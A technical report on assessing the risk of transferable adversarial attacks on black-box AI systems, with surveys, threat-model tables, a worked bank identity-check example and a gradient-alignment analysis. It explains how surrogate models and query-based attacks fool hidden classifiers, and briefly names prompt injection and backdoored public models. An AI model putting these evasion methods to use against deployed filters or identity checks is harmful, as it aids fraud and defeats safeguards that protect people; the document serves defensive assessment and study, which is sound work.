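# Realistic threat models for black-box AI systems: assessing the harm from transferable attacks

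## What a black-box AI system hides, and which attacks still reach it

Users of a black-box AI system can send it inputs and receive outputs, but they cannot inspect the model that produces those outputs. The model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs come out right. Most companies that sell access to a model keep its weights on their own servers, which protects their investment and denies attackers the most direct way to make the model fail. An attacker can still prepare an attack on another model and try it on the hidden one, and researchers have known since 2013 that this can work. Anyone who runs, buys or regulates a black-box system therefore needs to know how likely such an attack is to succeed and what damage it would do. Different authors use the same terms for different things, so this section defines them first.

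### A photo filter and its attacker

An online second-hand marketplace, for example, might use a classifier (a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list) to identify the object in each photo that sellers upload. The site rejects every photo labelled "knife". The attacker is a seller who wants to list knives, and the classifier is the target model, the deployed model that an attacker wants to affect.

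Suppose first that the seller has obtained the classifier's weights. This is called white-box access, and it lets the seller compute gradients. For a photo, the gradient is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, that gives how much the model's error would change if that value rose slightly. The seller can then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. Because a photo has so many pixels, these small changes can together make the classifier choose a label other than "knife" while a person still sees a knife. The altered photo is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose to make a model give a wrong output.

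Write $f$ for the target model, $x$ for the original photo and $y$ for its correct label. In the notation that Liu, Chen and colleagues used in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), an untargeted attack looks for an altered photo $x^*$ such that

$$f(x^*) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x^*) \le B,$$

where $d$ measures how far the altered photo has moved from the original and $B$ caps that distance. A targeted attack replaces the first condition with $f(x^*) = y^*$, where $y^*$ is one wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The seller needs only an untargeted attack, since any label but "knife" gets the photo onto the site. A seller who wants the knife to appear under "bicycle" needs a targeted one, and that is much harder. On a list of a thousand labels, 999 answers satisfy the untargeted condition and one satisfies the targeted condition.

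In reality the seller has black-box access, which means having no weights and, at most, being able to send inputs and see outputs. Published definitions differ on how much an attacker must know for an attack to count as white-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls anything between that and black-box "gray-box". *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of machine-learning security, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its training data. An attacker who knows the training data but not the weights is therefore gray-box under the first definition and white-box under the second. It is clearer to classify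 attackers only by whether they have the weights, because access to the weights determines whether they can compute the target's gradients. Anything else they know can be described separately.

Without the weights, the direct gradient attack is gone. For someone who can only alter inputs, two routes remain.

One option is a query-based attack, in which the seller uploads many slightly different versions of the photo to the target, watches how its answers change, and keeps the edits that help. With enough answers, the seller can estimate the missing gradient.

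The other is to use a surrogate model $g$ that stands in for the target $f$. The seller has $g$'s weights, so they can use gradients to solve the problem above for $g$, then upload the photo in the hope that the solution also holds for $f$. If the seller makes no trial queries to the target, this is a transfer attack in the strict sense.

Which attacks are possible depends mostly on the operator. If a marketplace closes an account after three rejected photos, the seller gets almost no queries. If it logs uploads and looks for long runs of near-identical images, each query is a risk. Some classifiers, such as a scanner deep inside a company's mail system, give outsiders no answer at all. Where queries are few, logged or impossible, only transfer attacks remain. The attacker prepares these on their own machine, where the operator cannot log the preparation. However, the seller can't find out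 whether a photo works until they use it for real.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "the most practical" because they need no inside knowledge and go through interfaces built for normal use. These reasons explain why the attacks are easy to start, but they don't establish how often the attacks succeed.

### The discovery of transfer, 2013 to 2016

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer between networks. In the most telling test, the researchers split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained two differently shaped networks on one half and a third network on the other. For each network, they altered a set of test digits until it got all of them wrong, then fed that set to the other networks. Between networks trained on different halves, 5% to 8% of the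 altered digits still caused an error, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the alterations raised the rate to between 22% and 50%, while enlarged random noise stayed below 3%. Between the two networks trained on the same half, the rate was 26% in one direction and 6% in the other. The altered digits thus fooled other networks more often than chance would explain, but far from reliably on these small networks.

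Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that when several models misclassify the same adversarial example, they often agree on the wrong label. They attributed this agreement to the models having learned similar weights from similar data.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used transferability to attack commercial services from Amazon and Google. Each service trained a classifier on a customer's data and hosted it behind an interface. The researchers uploaded handwritten digits for training, then attacked each classifier as outsiders who could see only the labels it returned. They had the service label 100 digits, trained a surrogate model on those labels, and used the surrogate to choose further queries, for 800 in all. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits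 they made with their best 800-query surrogate, and the Google classifier misclassified 88.94%. They also tried to reduce the number of queries, since a real attacker may face a quota or a defender who is watching.

Those percentages should be discounted somewhat. Both classifiers already got about 8% of the unaltered digits wrong, and the alterations were large, shifting each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. The researchers' best surrogate was also the same simple kind of model (logistic regression) that Amazon's documentation described, though they found that documentation only while analysing the results. And they knew the task and the training data exactly, because they had supplied both. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the target's weights or model type, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who must also guess at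 the data.

It also combined the two routes, using queries to build the surrogate and transfer to deliver the attack. Liu and colleagues dropped the queries. Their surrogates were public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They attacked Clarifai, a company that sold image classification, without knowing its model or training data. Even its list of labels differed from ImageNet's.

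Before going to Clarifai, they tested five such networks against one another on 100 photos. In their main test, untargeted examples made on a single surrogate transferred well, and every other network got at least 61% of them wrong. Targeted examples rarely transferred, with another network giving the chosen label at most 4% of the time. They then prepared each image on four networks at once, reasoning that an image that fools four models is more likely to fool a fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network it was.

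Liu and colleagues then sent the images to Clarifai. Of the 100 targeted images prepared on several surrogates, 76% received labels unrelated to their true content, but only 18% received labels close to the one the researchers had chosen. With a single surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers had to judge for themselves which labels were close, because Clarifai's list of labels did not match the surrogates' list.

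A success rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal on the target, so it has no meaning without that goal. The same hundred images had a success rate of 76% for a seller who wants to get the knife past the filter and 18% for one who wants it listed as a bicycle.

### The wider sense of "transferable attack"

All of this work transferred altered images from one model to another. *Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering seven types of attack, uses "transferable attack" more broadly, to mean any attack that also compromises a system different from the one it was first built for. The systems may differ in their inputs, data, type of data, model, task or hardware.

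| Attack type | What the attacker does | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the finished model gets it wrong | Inputs to the deployed model |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger during training and sets it off later | Training data, then inputs |
| Data poisoning | Adds manipulated samples so that the model learns wrong patterns | Training data |
| Model stealing | Copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it | Outputs of the deployed model |
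| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data or other sensitive information | Outputs, or details of the architecture |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | Outputs of the deployed model |
| Side channel | Infers secrets from timing, power use, sound or other leakage | Physical or timing signals from the device |

The survey uses "evasion" for attacks with adversarial examples and "model stealing" for what other authors call model extraction. The right-hand column matters for a black-box assessment because hiding the weights hinders some of the seven attackers more than others. Someone who can slip samples into the training data, for example, acts before there are any finished weights to hide. Model stealing harms the model's owner and can also give the attacker a better surrogate for evasion. The list has no separate entry for prompt injection,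 in which a language model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in content it reads. Vassilev and colleagues list it separately among attacks on generative AI, and an assessment of any system built on a language model has to include it.

The survey's other list gives six ways in which an attack can carry over.

| Axis | What carries over | Example or typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One alteration works on many inputs | A single pattern that fools a classifier on most images in a dataset |
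| Domain | An attack built on one dataset works on another | Patterns learned from paintings or cartoons that fool a classifier of photos |
| Modality | An attack built for one type of data works on another | Alterations computed on an image model that fool a video model |
| Model | An attack built on one model works on a different one | The surrogate and the hidden target |
| Task | An attack built for one task disrupts a related one | From naming the object in an image to locating objects in it |
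| Hardware | An attack that uses one device's physical medium works on a different device | An attack that crosses from one hardware platform to another |

The model axis is the most directly relevant to hidden weights. The instance axis need not involve a hidden model, because an attacker with full white-box access can also look for one pattern that makes the model misclassify many photos. Finding such a pattern saves a seller work, because the seller can reuse it on every listing. Real attacks tend to cross several axes at once. The Clarifai test crossed both models and training sets, as would an attack by a seller whose surrogate was trained on holiday snapshots.

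Wang and colleagues use "transfer" so broadly that it covers two quite different things. It ordinarily means that an attack built in one place works in another. But they also count model inversion, in which information leaks from a single model, as a kind of cross-domain attack because it leads from the model back to the data. The six axes are best used as a checklist of ways an attack might spread beyond the case being assessed, though they do not measure how likely that is.

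### The order of an assessment

An assessment begins with a threat model, which describes what attackers want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. Papernot and colleagues, in the *SoK* survey, argue that a system's security can be measured only against the goals and capabilities it is meant to withstand. The threat model has to come before any testing because it determines which surrogate, which data and how many queries the testers may use. Wang and colleagues point out that many studies give the attacker the training data or the distribution of labels, which attackers of real systems rarely have. A test that assumes this access can produce a high success rate for an unrealistic attacker.

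The assessor then tests transfer by preparing attacks within the limits just described, sending them to the target, and counting how many achieve the stated goal.

The third step is to estimate the harm separately for security, privacy, social effects and money, since different people bear each kind. Membership inference hurts the people whose records are in the training data, while model stealing hurts the company that paid for the training. An attack's success rate alone is not enough to estimate these harms. The *SoK* survey describes the model as one stage in a chain that runs from data collection to a person or machine acting on the output. A wrong label on a knife does limited damage if staff check every new listing before it appears, and more if the site publishes listings immediately.

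Defences come last because choosing among them depends on both earlier results. NIST's taxonomy defines risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. The transfer test helps assess the threat, and the estimate of harm helps assess the severity. How much risk to accept is a separate decision, and Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a level because it depends too much on the application. In the marketplace, a limit on uploads would slow down a seller who works by trial and error but would not stop one who arrives with a photo prepared in advance. To catch that photo, the operator may need a second check that does not rely on the classifier.

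## Writing down what an attacker can see, send and afford

A threat model for the seller who wants to list knives would fit on half a page. The seller wants the classifier to give their photos any label except "knife". They know that the site uses an image classifier and roughly what photos it handles, but they don't have its weights or training data. They can upload photos and see which listings appear, until the site closes their account. They can spend only a few evenings on the attack, because selling a few knives earns a limited amount of money. If any of these details changes, a different set of attacks becomes possible.

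### Goal, knowledge, capability and cost

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and recommend adding cost. They divide goals by what the attacker damages. An attack on availability degrades the model, possibly until it is unusable. An attack on integrity makes particular outputs wrong but leaves the model working for everyone else, as the seller's attack does. An attack on confidentiality obtains the model itself or information about its training data. Within these classes, the goal still needs wording exact enough to test, such as "Get a photo of a knife published without a member of staff seeing it" rather than the vague "Fool the classifier". The knife example also covers everything between the classifier's label and the published listing.

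Knowledge covers what attackers have or know, and capability covers what they can change or observe. For example, an attacker who downloads a public photo collection gains knowledge of part of a classifier's training data. Being able to edit the websites that supply the collection is a capability, because it lets the attacker change what the next classifier learns.

Cost determines whether a capable attacker would bother. Suppose that preparing an attack costs $F$ once, that each attempt costs a further $m$, and that the attacker makes $N$ attempts, each of which brings in $G$ with probability $s$. The attack pays if

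$$sG > m + \frac{F}{N}.$$

The cost per attempt includes fees, accounts lost to bans and the risk of prosecution. Researchers rarely estimate any of this. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. Attack papers counted queries instead, which leaves out most of $F$ for an attacker who has to learn the techniques first.

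### Four axes for knowledge and capability

Two assessors can fill in "knowledge" and "capability" quite differently for the same attacker. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) made the two headings more precise for attacks on image classifiers by splitting them into four axes.

| Axis | Settings, from least to most useful for the attacker | The knife seller |
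|---|---|---|
| Query access | No trial queries; interactive queries | Interactive, until the site closes the account |
| Detail of the returned output | Label only; scores for the top few labels; scores for every label | Less than a label: the listing appears or it doesn't |
| Quality of the attacker's data | No overlap with the target's data; partial overlap; complete overlap | Partial |
| Quantity of that data | Too little to train a useful model; enough | Enough |

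Query access here means trial queries, so an attacker without it can still send the attack itself. An attacker can also have unlimited query access without being able to read the weights. For example, some companies ship encrypted models that customers run inside a protected part of their own processors.

Suya and colleagues define data quality by how much the distributions of the attacker's and the target's data overlap, so the overlap can be complete even if the two share no files. A seller has complete overlap with the marketplace's data if their photos show the same kinds of object, were taken in the same way and are sorted under the same labels. A seller with only holiday snapshots has partial overlap at best. The threshold for quantity is looser. An assessor might call the data sufficient if a surrogate trained on it comes within a chosen margin of the target's accuracy.

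Public pretrained models complicate both data axes. An attacker who downloads a trained network may have no data of their own but still benefits from the data used to train it. Suya and colleagues treat this as a sub-axis, recording the attacker's own data as zero and setting data quality by the network's training data.

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 published attacks this way. Twelve of the 24 cells in their table are empty, including all eight that combine plentiful data with partial or no overlap. Yet they consider plentiful, partly similar data perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since attackers can collect images from the internet but can seldom sample from a company's private data. They also found only one attack designed for targets that return scores for just their top few labels, though commercial services often work that way. Clarifai's models, for example, returned scores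 for at most 200 labels.

An empty cell means that nobody in the survey measured the risk there, not that the risk is low. Attackers can always ignore information, so someone who sees scores can do at least as well as someone who sees only labels. For example, Suya and colleagues adapted a strong attack to a target that returns only its top label and that label's score. With 100,000 queries allowed per attack, their version beat the existing attack for that setting, but an older method that used only the label mostly beat theirs.

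An assessor whose attacker falls in an empty cell can therefore estimate a range for the risk. Results from a cell where the attacker has less give a rough lower limit, and results from a cell where the attacker has more, such as complete overlap, give a rough upper limit. The range can be wide because losing the overlap can sharply reduce an attack's success. Neither limit is strict, since someone may publish a better attack. Papers also assume different access, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

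The taxonomy covers only attacks on a finished model. An attacker who can plant training data needs a separate entry.

### What outsiders can reach in practice

The axes describe what access is possible, but an assessor also wants to know what is common. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what third parties could access in one of their projects. In 32.8% of cases, third parties could submit inputs and see the outputs. In 25.1%, they had no access to anything. In 7.4%, they could submit inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker who wanted to alter an input would have to use a transfer attack. A further 25.1% of respondents skipped at least one of the relevant questions, and the rest reported rarer combinations of access.

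White-box evasion requires access to both the model and its inputs. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 4.1% of respondents reported that third parties had both, so research that assumes white-box access applies to about one project in 25. The share rose to 34.6% when they no longer required access to the model.

Survey respondents also reported how many outputs a third party could obtain by querying the model over its lifetime. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the number of queries that published attacks need.

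| Number of queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most practitioners who answered allow no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The attacks in eight of the 11 evasion papers need between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that fewer than 5% of respondents chose. Those attacks are still relevant because they work where queries are unlimited, but attacks that need fewer queries could run against more projects. Adding up the rows shows that an attack that needs 1,000 queries could run against about 24% of the projects. Grosse and colleagues estimate that one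 needing fewer than 100 could run against between 28.8% and 44.4%, depending on how many queries the "under 100" group allows.

Poisoning research has also assumed generous access to training data. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier survey, 13 let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three allowed more. Only 6.6% of surveyed practitioners said third parties could access their training data. However, some projects restrict access to data that came from the open web, where an attacker could have changed it before it was collected. Among respondents whose training data was closed to third parties, 47.1% took none of it from public sources, while 10% took more than three quarters from public sources.

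These figures can help an assessor check assumptions, but they have weaknesses. The answers date from 21 April to 6 July 2023, and companies have since found many new uses for AI, so an assessor should look for later surveys before relying on these figures. The respondents came mostly from Europe and North America, and only about half had models in production. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results provide little information about products built on another company's language model. The survey also groups clients with employees instead of with third parties, so the outsider figures may omit fraudsters who sign up as paying customers, and true exposure could be higher.

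Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between the access a project allowed and its respondent's knowledge of security. They suggest that access may depend on the business model or the application instead. A competent security team is therefore weak evidence that a model is hard to reach, and an assessor interviewing an operator has to check the actual limits.

### Hidden systems with public parts

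The survey also undermines the idea that a system is either black-box or not. Among the respondents, 48.1% said that they took a third party's model and fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on their own data. About a quarter used no third-party models at all. If the starting model is public, an attacker can download it and hold a close relative of the target, with weights that were identical before fine-tuning began. The operator's final weights remain secret, so this is still black-box access as defined here, but the attacker has a far better surrogate than a stranger to the system would have. (The operator may also inherit any backdoor that somebody planted in the public model.)

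Suppliers license some third-party models privately, so the 48.1% figure overstates how often an outsider could obtain the starting model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that networks trained on ImageNet are such a common starting point for vision systems that an attacker can easily guess some of a target's details. But knowing the starting model doesn't guarantee success. They cite a 2021 evaluation by Richards and colleagues in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

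Listing the parts of the system separately is more useful than labelling the whole system "black-box", because an outsider may be able to learn more about some parts than others. For a typical classifier, the parts might be the starting model, the fine-tuning data, the code that prepares each input, the threshold for acting on a score, and any fixed rules around the model. The assessor notes whether an outsider can download each part, infer it from the outputs or only guess at it.

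### Who attacks, and whether they would use gradients

Wang and colleagues name four kinds of attacker who might use transferable attacks. Criminals may evade a fraud filter or steal a model for money. States and state-sponsored groups want to harm rivals by attacking physical infrastructure or spreading disinformation. Malicious insiders know part of the system and want to avoid being traced. Researchers and ethical hackers want to demonstrate a weakness, usually without doing harm.

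These attackers differ most in how they weigh cost. A criminal compares an attack with other ways of making the same money. A state may accept a large $F$ for a single success. An insider at the operator might copy the weights, which would break the black-box assumption and require a separate threat model. Researchers earn a salary for preparing attacks that would be unprofitable for a thief, so the attacks they publish are a poor guide to what thieves do.

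Apruzzese and colleagues use that difference to argue that real attackers choose the cheapest method that works, which seldom involves computing a gradient. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small subset of the rest the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

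A 2021 contest supports the same conclusion. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so query counts alone would not show how much time each solution took.

Raff and colleagues extend the argument to attackers with full white-box knowledge. They note that someone able to alter a medical scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. They rate white-box evasion as impractical against an average company and black-box evasion as realistic. These ratings rest on their own judgement, but even these sceptics of the field's threat models think a company might face black-box evasion, which is a reason not to read Apruzzese and colleagues too broadly.

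The evidence that real attackers use simple methods has gaps. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and an attack using a photo prepared on a private machine may look like an ordinary mistake by the model. The phishing sample contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that they don't for systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, and adds that outsiders cannot normally query such systems. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it adds no independent evidence of that.

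Attackers can target a model without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. This procedure is much like a gradient-based attack, but searches less efficiently. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that realistic changes that need few resources lowered detection of phishing pages by 3% to 10%, although some detectors were unaffected.

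The most serious objection to the argument from cost is that attacks can be reused. Wang and colleagues point out that transfer lets attackers use one piece of work against several targets, so in the inequality above, $N$ grows and $F/N$ shrinks. A skilled attacker could also sell a finished pattern to a thousand people with no knowledge of machine learning, each of whom would pay a small part of what it cost to make. Published research could supply such patterns too, since about half of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with public source code. Malware already has a market of this kind. Raff and colleagues describe "packing" tools, which scramble a program's contents so that scanners fail to recognise it, as an easy commodity.

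That precedent shows that criminals reuse tools they could not have written, but it supports only part of the objection. Packers involve no machine learning, and a malware author who already has one gains little from an adversarial example. A reusable attack must also do more than fool one hidden model. The buyer's photos differ from the maker's, so the pattern must work on inputs the maker never saw. It must also survive the operator's next round of retraining, which Raff and colleagues recommend partly because it makes prepared attacks expire. If a thousand people can buy a pattern, the operator can buy it too and block it. Wang and colleagues support their claim about criminals by citing academic demonstrations of model theft, which show that the technique works but not that a trade in attacks exists.

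On balance, cost is a good guide to what most criminals will try first, but a much weaker reason to leave transfer attacks out of a threat model, especially where many organisations use the same supplier's model and one pattern could work against all of them. The threat model should include the cheapest other route to the same goal and an estimate of its cost. If the operator closes that route, the transfer attack becomes more attractive, and the assessor has to revise the entry.

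### A worked threat model: a bank's remote identity check

Suppose a bank lets people open accounts from home through its app. An applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and a model compares the two faces and returns "match" or "no match". The bank rents this model from a supplier, which keeps the weights secret even from the bank. After three failures with the same document, the application goes to a member of staff. The attacker is an outside fraudster who holds a stolen document.

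| Entry | What the assessor writes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get "match" for the fraudster's selfie and the victim's document, and so open an account in the victim's name | The bank's description of the fraud it fears |
| Query access | Three attempts per document; possibly more through the supplier's other customers | The bank's rules; the second part is an assumption |
| Detail of the output | "Match" or "no match", without a score | Test of the app |
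| Data | A handful of selfies taken through the app; very many other face photos from the internet | Assumption |
| Public models | Several face-recognition networks that anyone can download; relation to the target unknown | Question for the supplier |
| What the attacker can alter | Their own appearance in front of the camera; perhaps the image file itself | The second part needs a test of the app |
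| Cost | A stolen document for every three attempts, skilled time to prepare, and a photo of the fraudster in the bank's records | Estimate by the bank's fraud team |
| Cheapest other route | Pay somebody to open an account under their own name and hand it over | Estimate by the bank's fraud team |

The fraudster's goal is closer in difficulty to a targeted attack, although it looks untargeted because only one of the model's two answers is wrong. The model has to match the fraudster's face to one particular person's, so looking unlike themselves would not be enough. A gang with hundreds of stolen documents has an easier task, because it can start with the victims its members already resemble. The bank should list that gang as a separate attacker.

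Query access is the entry most likely to be wrong. The supplier sells the same model to other firms, and one of them may allow unlimited retries or show a score. The relevant limit is the loosest one that any customer offers, and only the supplier knows it. If the bank considers only its own three-attempt limit, it may wrongly conclude that query-based attacks are impossible. The bank's own app may also reveal more than intended if it tells a rejected applicant to remove their glasses or find better light.

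The data entry has two parts because they fall in different places on the axes. Suya and colleagues give face recognition as an example of scarce high-quality data, since an attacker may find only a few faces photographed under the same conditions as the target's training images. Photos from the internet are plentiful but only partly similar, which puts the fraudster in one of the empty cells. The assessor can look for bounds on the fraudster's success among attacks that see only labels. Those with no data give a lower bound, and those with plenty of closely matching data give an upper bound. If the fraudster can make just three queries, even the lower bound is too high, because these attacks usually need many more. The test should then treat the fraudster as having no trial queries.

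The table must also describe the whole check, not only the model. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers stop bulk attacks, and the final response is delayed, so it is hard for a spammer to learn what worked. The bank's check may also include a test that the selfie shows a live person, a comparison with known stolen documents and a delay before the account can send money. A "match" meets the fraudster's goal only if the application also passes all of these. The cost to the bank of a wrongly opened account is a separate calculation.

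Other attackers need their own versions of the table. An engineer at the supplier can see the weights, so most of the entries about data and queries no longer apply, and the bank's best protection may be its contract with the supplier. A researcher whom the bank hires to test the check should work under the fraudster's entries, with the same three attempts and no help from the supplier. If the supplier then discloses that it fine-tuned one of the public face-recognition networks, the assessor updates the relevant row and the researcher repeats the test with that network as the surrogate.

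## Why an attack built on one model can work on another

The researcher testing the bank's identity check might use a public face-recognition network to alter selfies and find that the supplier's hidden model accepts some of them. The two models' developers did not intend them to share this weakness. Knowing where a shared weakness comes from helps an assessor choose surrogate models, decide how large an alteration to allow for, and judge what to conclude from a failed attack.

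### From the surrogate to the target

In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains a surrogate model, finds a change to an input that alters the surrogate's output, and sends the changed input to the target model.

The easiest surrogate to obtain is a public model. An attacker can also train one on data that resembles the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, did this with handwritten eights and nines. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on a different 5,900, without querying the targets. Attacks prepared on the simpler surrogates worked about as well when those surrogates were trained on only a fifth as much data. An attacker can also copy the target by querying it and training a surrogate on its answers, as Papernot and colleagues did with Amazon's and Google's services, but not every threat model allows queries.

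In the second step, the attacker runs the gradient search from the marketplace example on the surrogate, usually in many small moves until the change reaches the permitted size.

### A first-order estimate

A short calculation by Demontis and colleagues shows what the third step depends on. A model's loss is a number that measures its error on an input. Write $\ell_t$ for the target's loss, $\mathbf{g}_t$ for the target's gradient at the original photo $x$, and $\mathbf{g}_s$ for the surrogate's gradient there. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes that the attacker makes to the pixels. If the changes are small, the target's loss rises by about

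$$\ell_t(x+\delta) - \ell_t(x) \approx \delta \cdot \mathbf{g}_t,$$

where the dot means multiplying each pixel's change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the results.

Suppose the change may have a total length of $\varepsilon$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attacker cannot see $\mathbf{g}_t$, so they spend the whole allowance in the direction of $\mathbf{g}_s$ and set $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathbf{g}_s/\lVert\mathbf{g}_s\rVert$. Substituting this into the first formula gives

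$$\Delta \ell_t \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{g}_s \cdot \mathbf{g}_t}{\lVert\mathbf{g}_s\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert\mathbf{g}_t\rVert \cos(\mathbf{g}_s, \mathbf{g}_t).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. An attacker with white-box access would move along $\mathbf{g}_t$ itself and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert\mathbf{g}_t\rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of this increase that the transferred attack achieves.

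If the target's gradient has length 2, the input change has length 0.5, and the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.3, a transfer attack raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. A white-box attack of the same size raises it by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. If the loss has to rise by 0.5 before the target changes its answer, the white-box attack works and the transfer attack fails. With an input change of length 1, the transfer attack raises the loss by 0.6 and succeeds.

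An attacker can thus make up for poor alignment with a larger change. In this example, the white-box attacker needs a change of length 0.25 and the transfer attacker needs one of about 0.83, which a person or a second check is more likely to notice. Whether the attack transfers at all can depend on how large a change the assessor allows in the threat model.

Even a modest cosine is far larger than chance would produce. In a photo with 150,000 pixel values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with the target's gradient, which helps explain why random noise of the same size rarely fools a model. If the limit applies to each pixel instead of to the total length, the attacker shifts every pixel by the full allowance and the formula uses a different measure of the gradient's size, but the argument is otherwise the same.

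### Three factors that affect transfer

Demontis and colleagues drew three factors from this analysis: the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. They tested these factors on six types of classifier, training a simple and a complex version of each. The simple versions were more tightly limited in how closely they could fit their training data.

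The size of the target's gradient, $\lVert\mathbf{g}_t\rVert$, determines how much damage any small change can do, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Within each type of classifier that has gradients, the complex version had larger gradients and was easier to attack. But an assessor can't use gradient size to rank different types of classifier, because the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients and was not the most vulnerable.

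Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's gradients. Surrogates with a higher cosine produced alterations more like those of a white-box attack and caused a larger share of the error that attack caused. Computing the cosine is quick and requires no attack, but it requires the target's weights, so an outside attacker can't check a surrogate this way. The bank's supplier could compare its own model with every popular public network in an afternoon. Some defences, such as *DRIFT* (2025), try to lower the cosine.

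To measure variability, Demontis and colleagues retrained a surrogate on different samples of the same kind of data and recorded how much its loss at a given input varied. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may have found a weak spot specific to one training run. The loss of simple surrogates varied less, and attacks on finished models transferred better from them. For poisoning attacks, however, the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the target, and alignment mattered more than variability.

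A second set of tests, on Android malware, confirmed the main results under tighter limits. Attackers could add up to 30 features to a program but remove none, so that the malware would still work. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and have no gradients, resisted these attacks much better than they had resisted attacks on digits. One of the digit trees changed its answer when a single pixel rose above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack prepared on another model had raised that pixel to 0.028. The digit attacks altered almost every pixel, so they were likely to affect every tree, whereas the malware attacks altered too few features to do so. A lack of gradients therefore doesn't make a target safe by itself, and the target's safety can depend on what the attacker can change.

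### Where the linear account fails

The calculation assumes the loss has a constant slope, which is accurate only for small changes to the input or very smooth models. Real attacks often make larger changes, and the slope shifts direction along the way.

Liu and colleagues measured the cosines between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks and found them all close to 0. By the formula, almost nothing should have transferred, but most of their untargeted examples did. To see why, they took a photo of an anemone fish and mapped how each network labelled altered versions of it, using one network's gradient and a random direction as the two axes. The region in which a network still recognised the fish had nearly the same outline for all five networks. A long enough step could therefore leave all five regions, even though the steepest way out differed between networks. One network also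 had a small hole inside its region, where slight alterations fooled only that network. The maps cover only thin slices through a space with a vast number of dimensions, so they illustrate this explanation but don't prove it.

*FlyHack* (2026) provides broader evidence that gradient cosines do not always track transfer rates. It compared 50 models based on the wiring of a fly's visual system with six conventional image networks. With alterations of a fixed size, 61% of attacks transferred between fly models and 50% between conventional networks of the same size. The average cosine was 0.14 for the fly models and −0.08 for the conventional networks, so half of the attacks transferred between conventional networks even though their gradients were slightly opposed on average. When the alterations were only as large as needed to fool the source model, 15% of attacks transferred between fly models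 and 29% between conventional networks.

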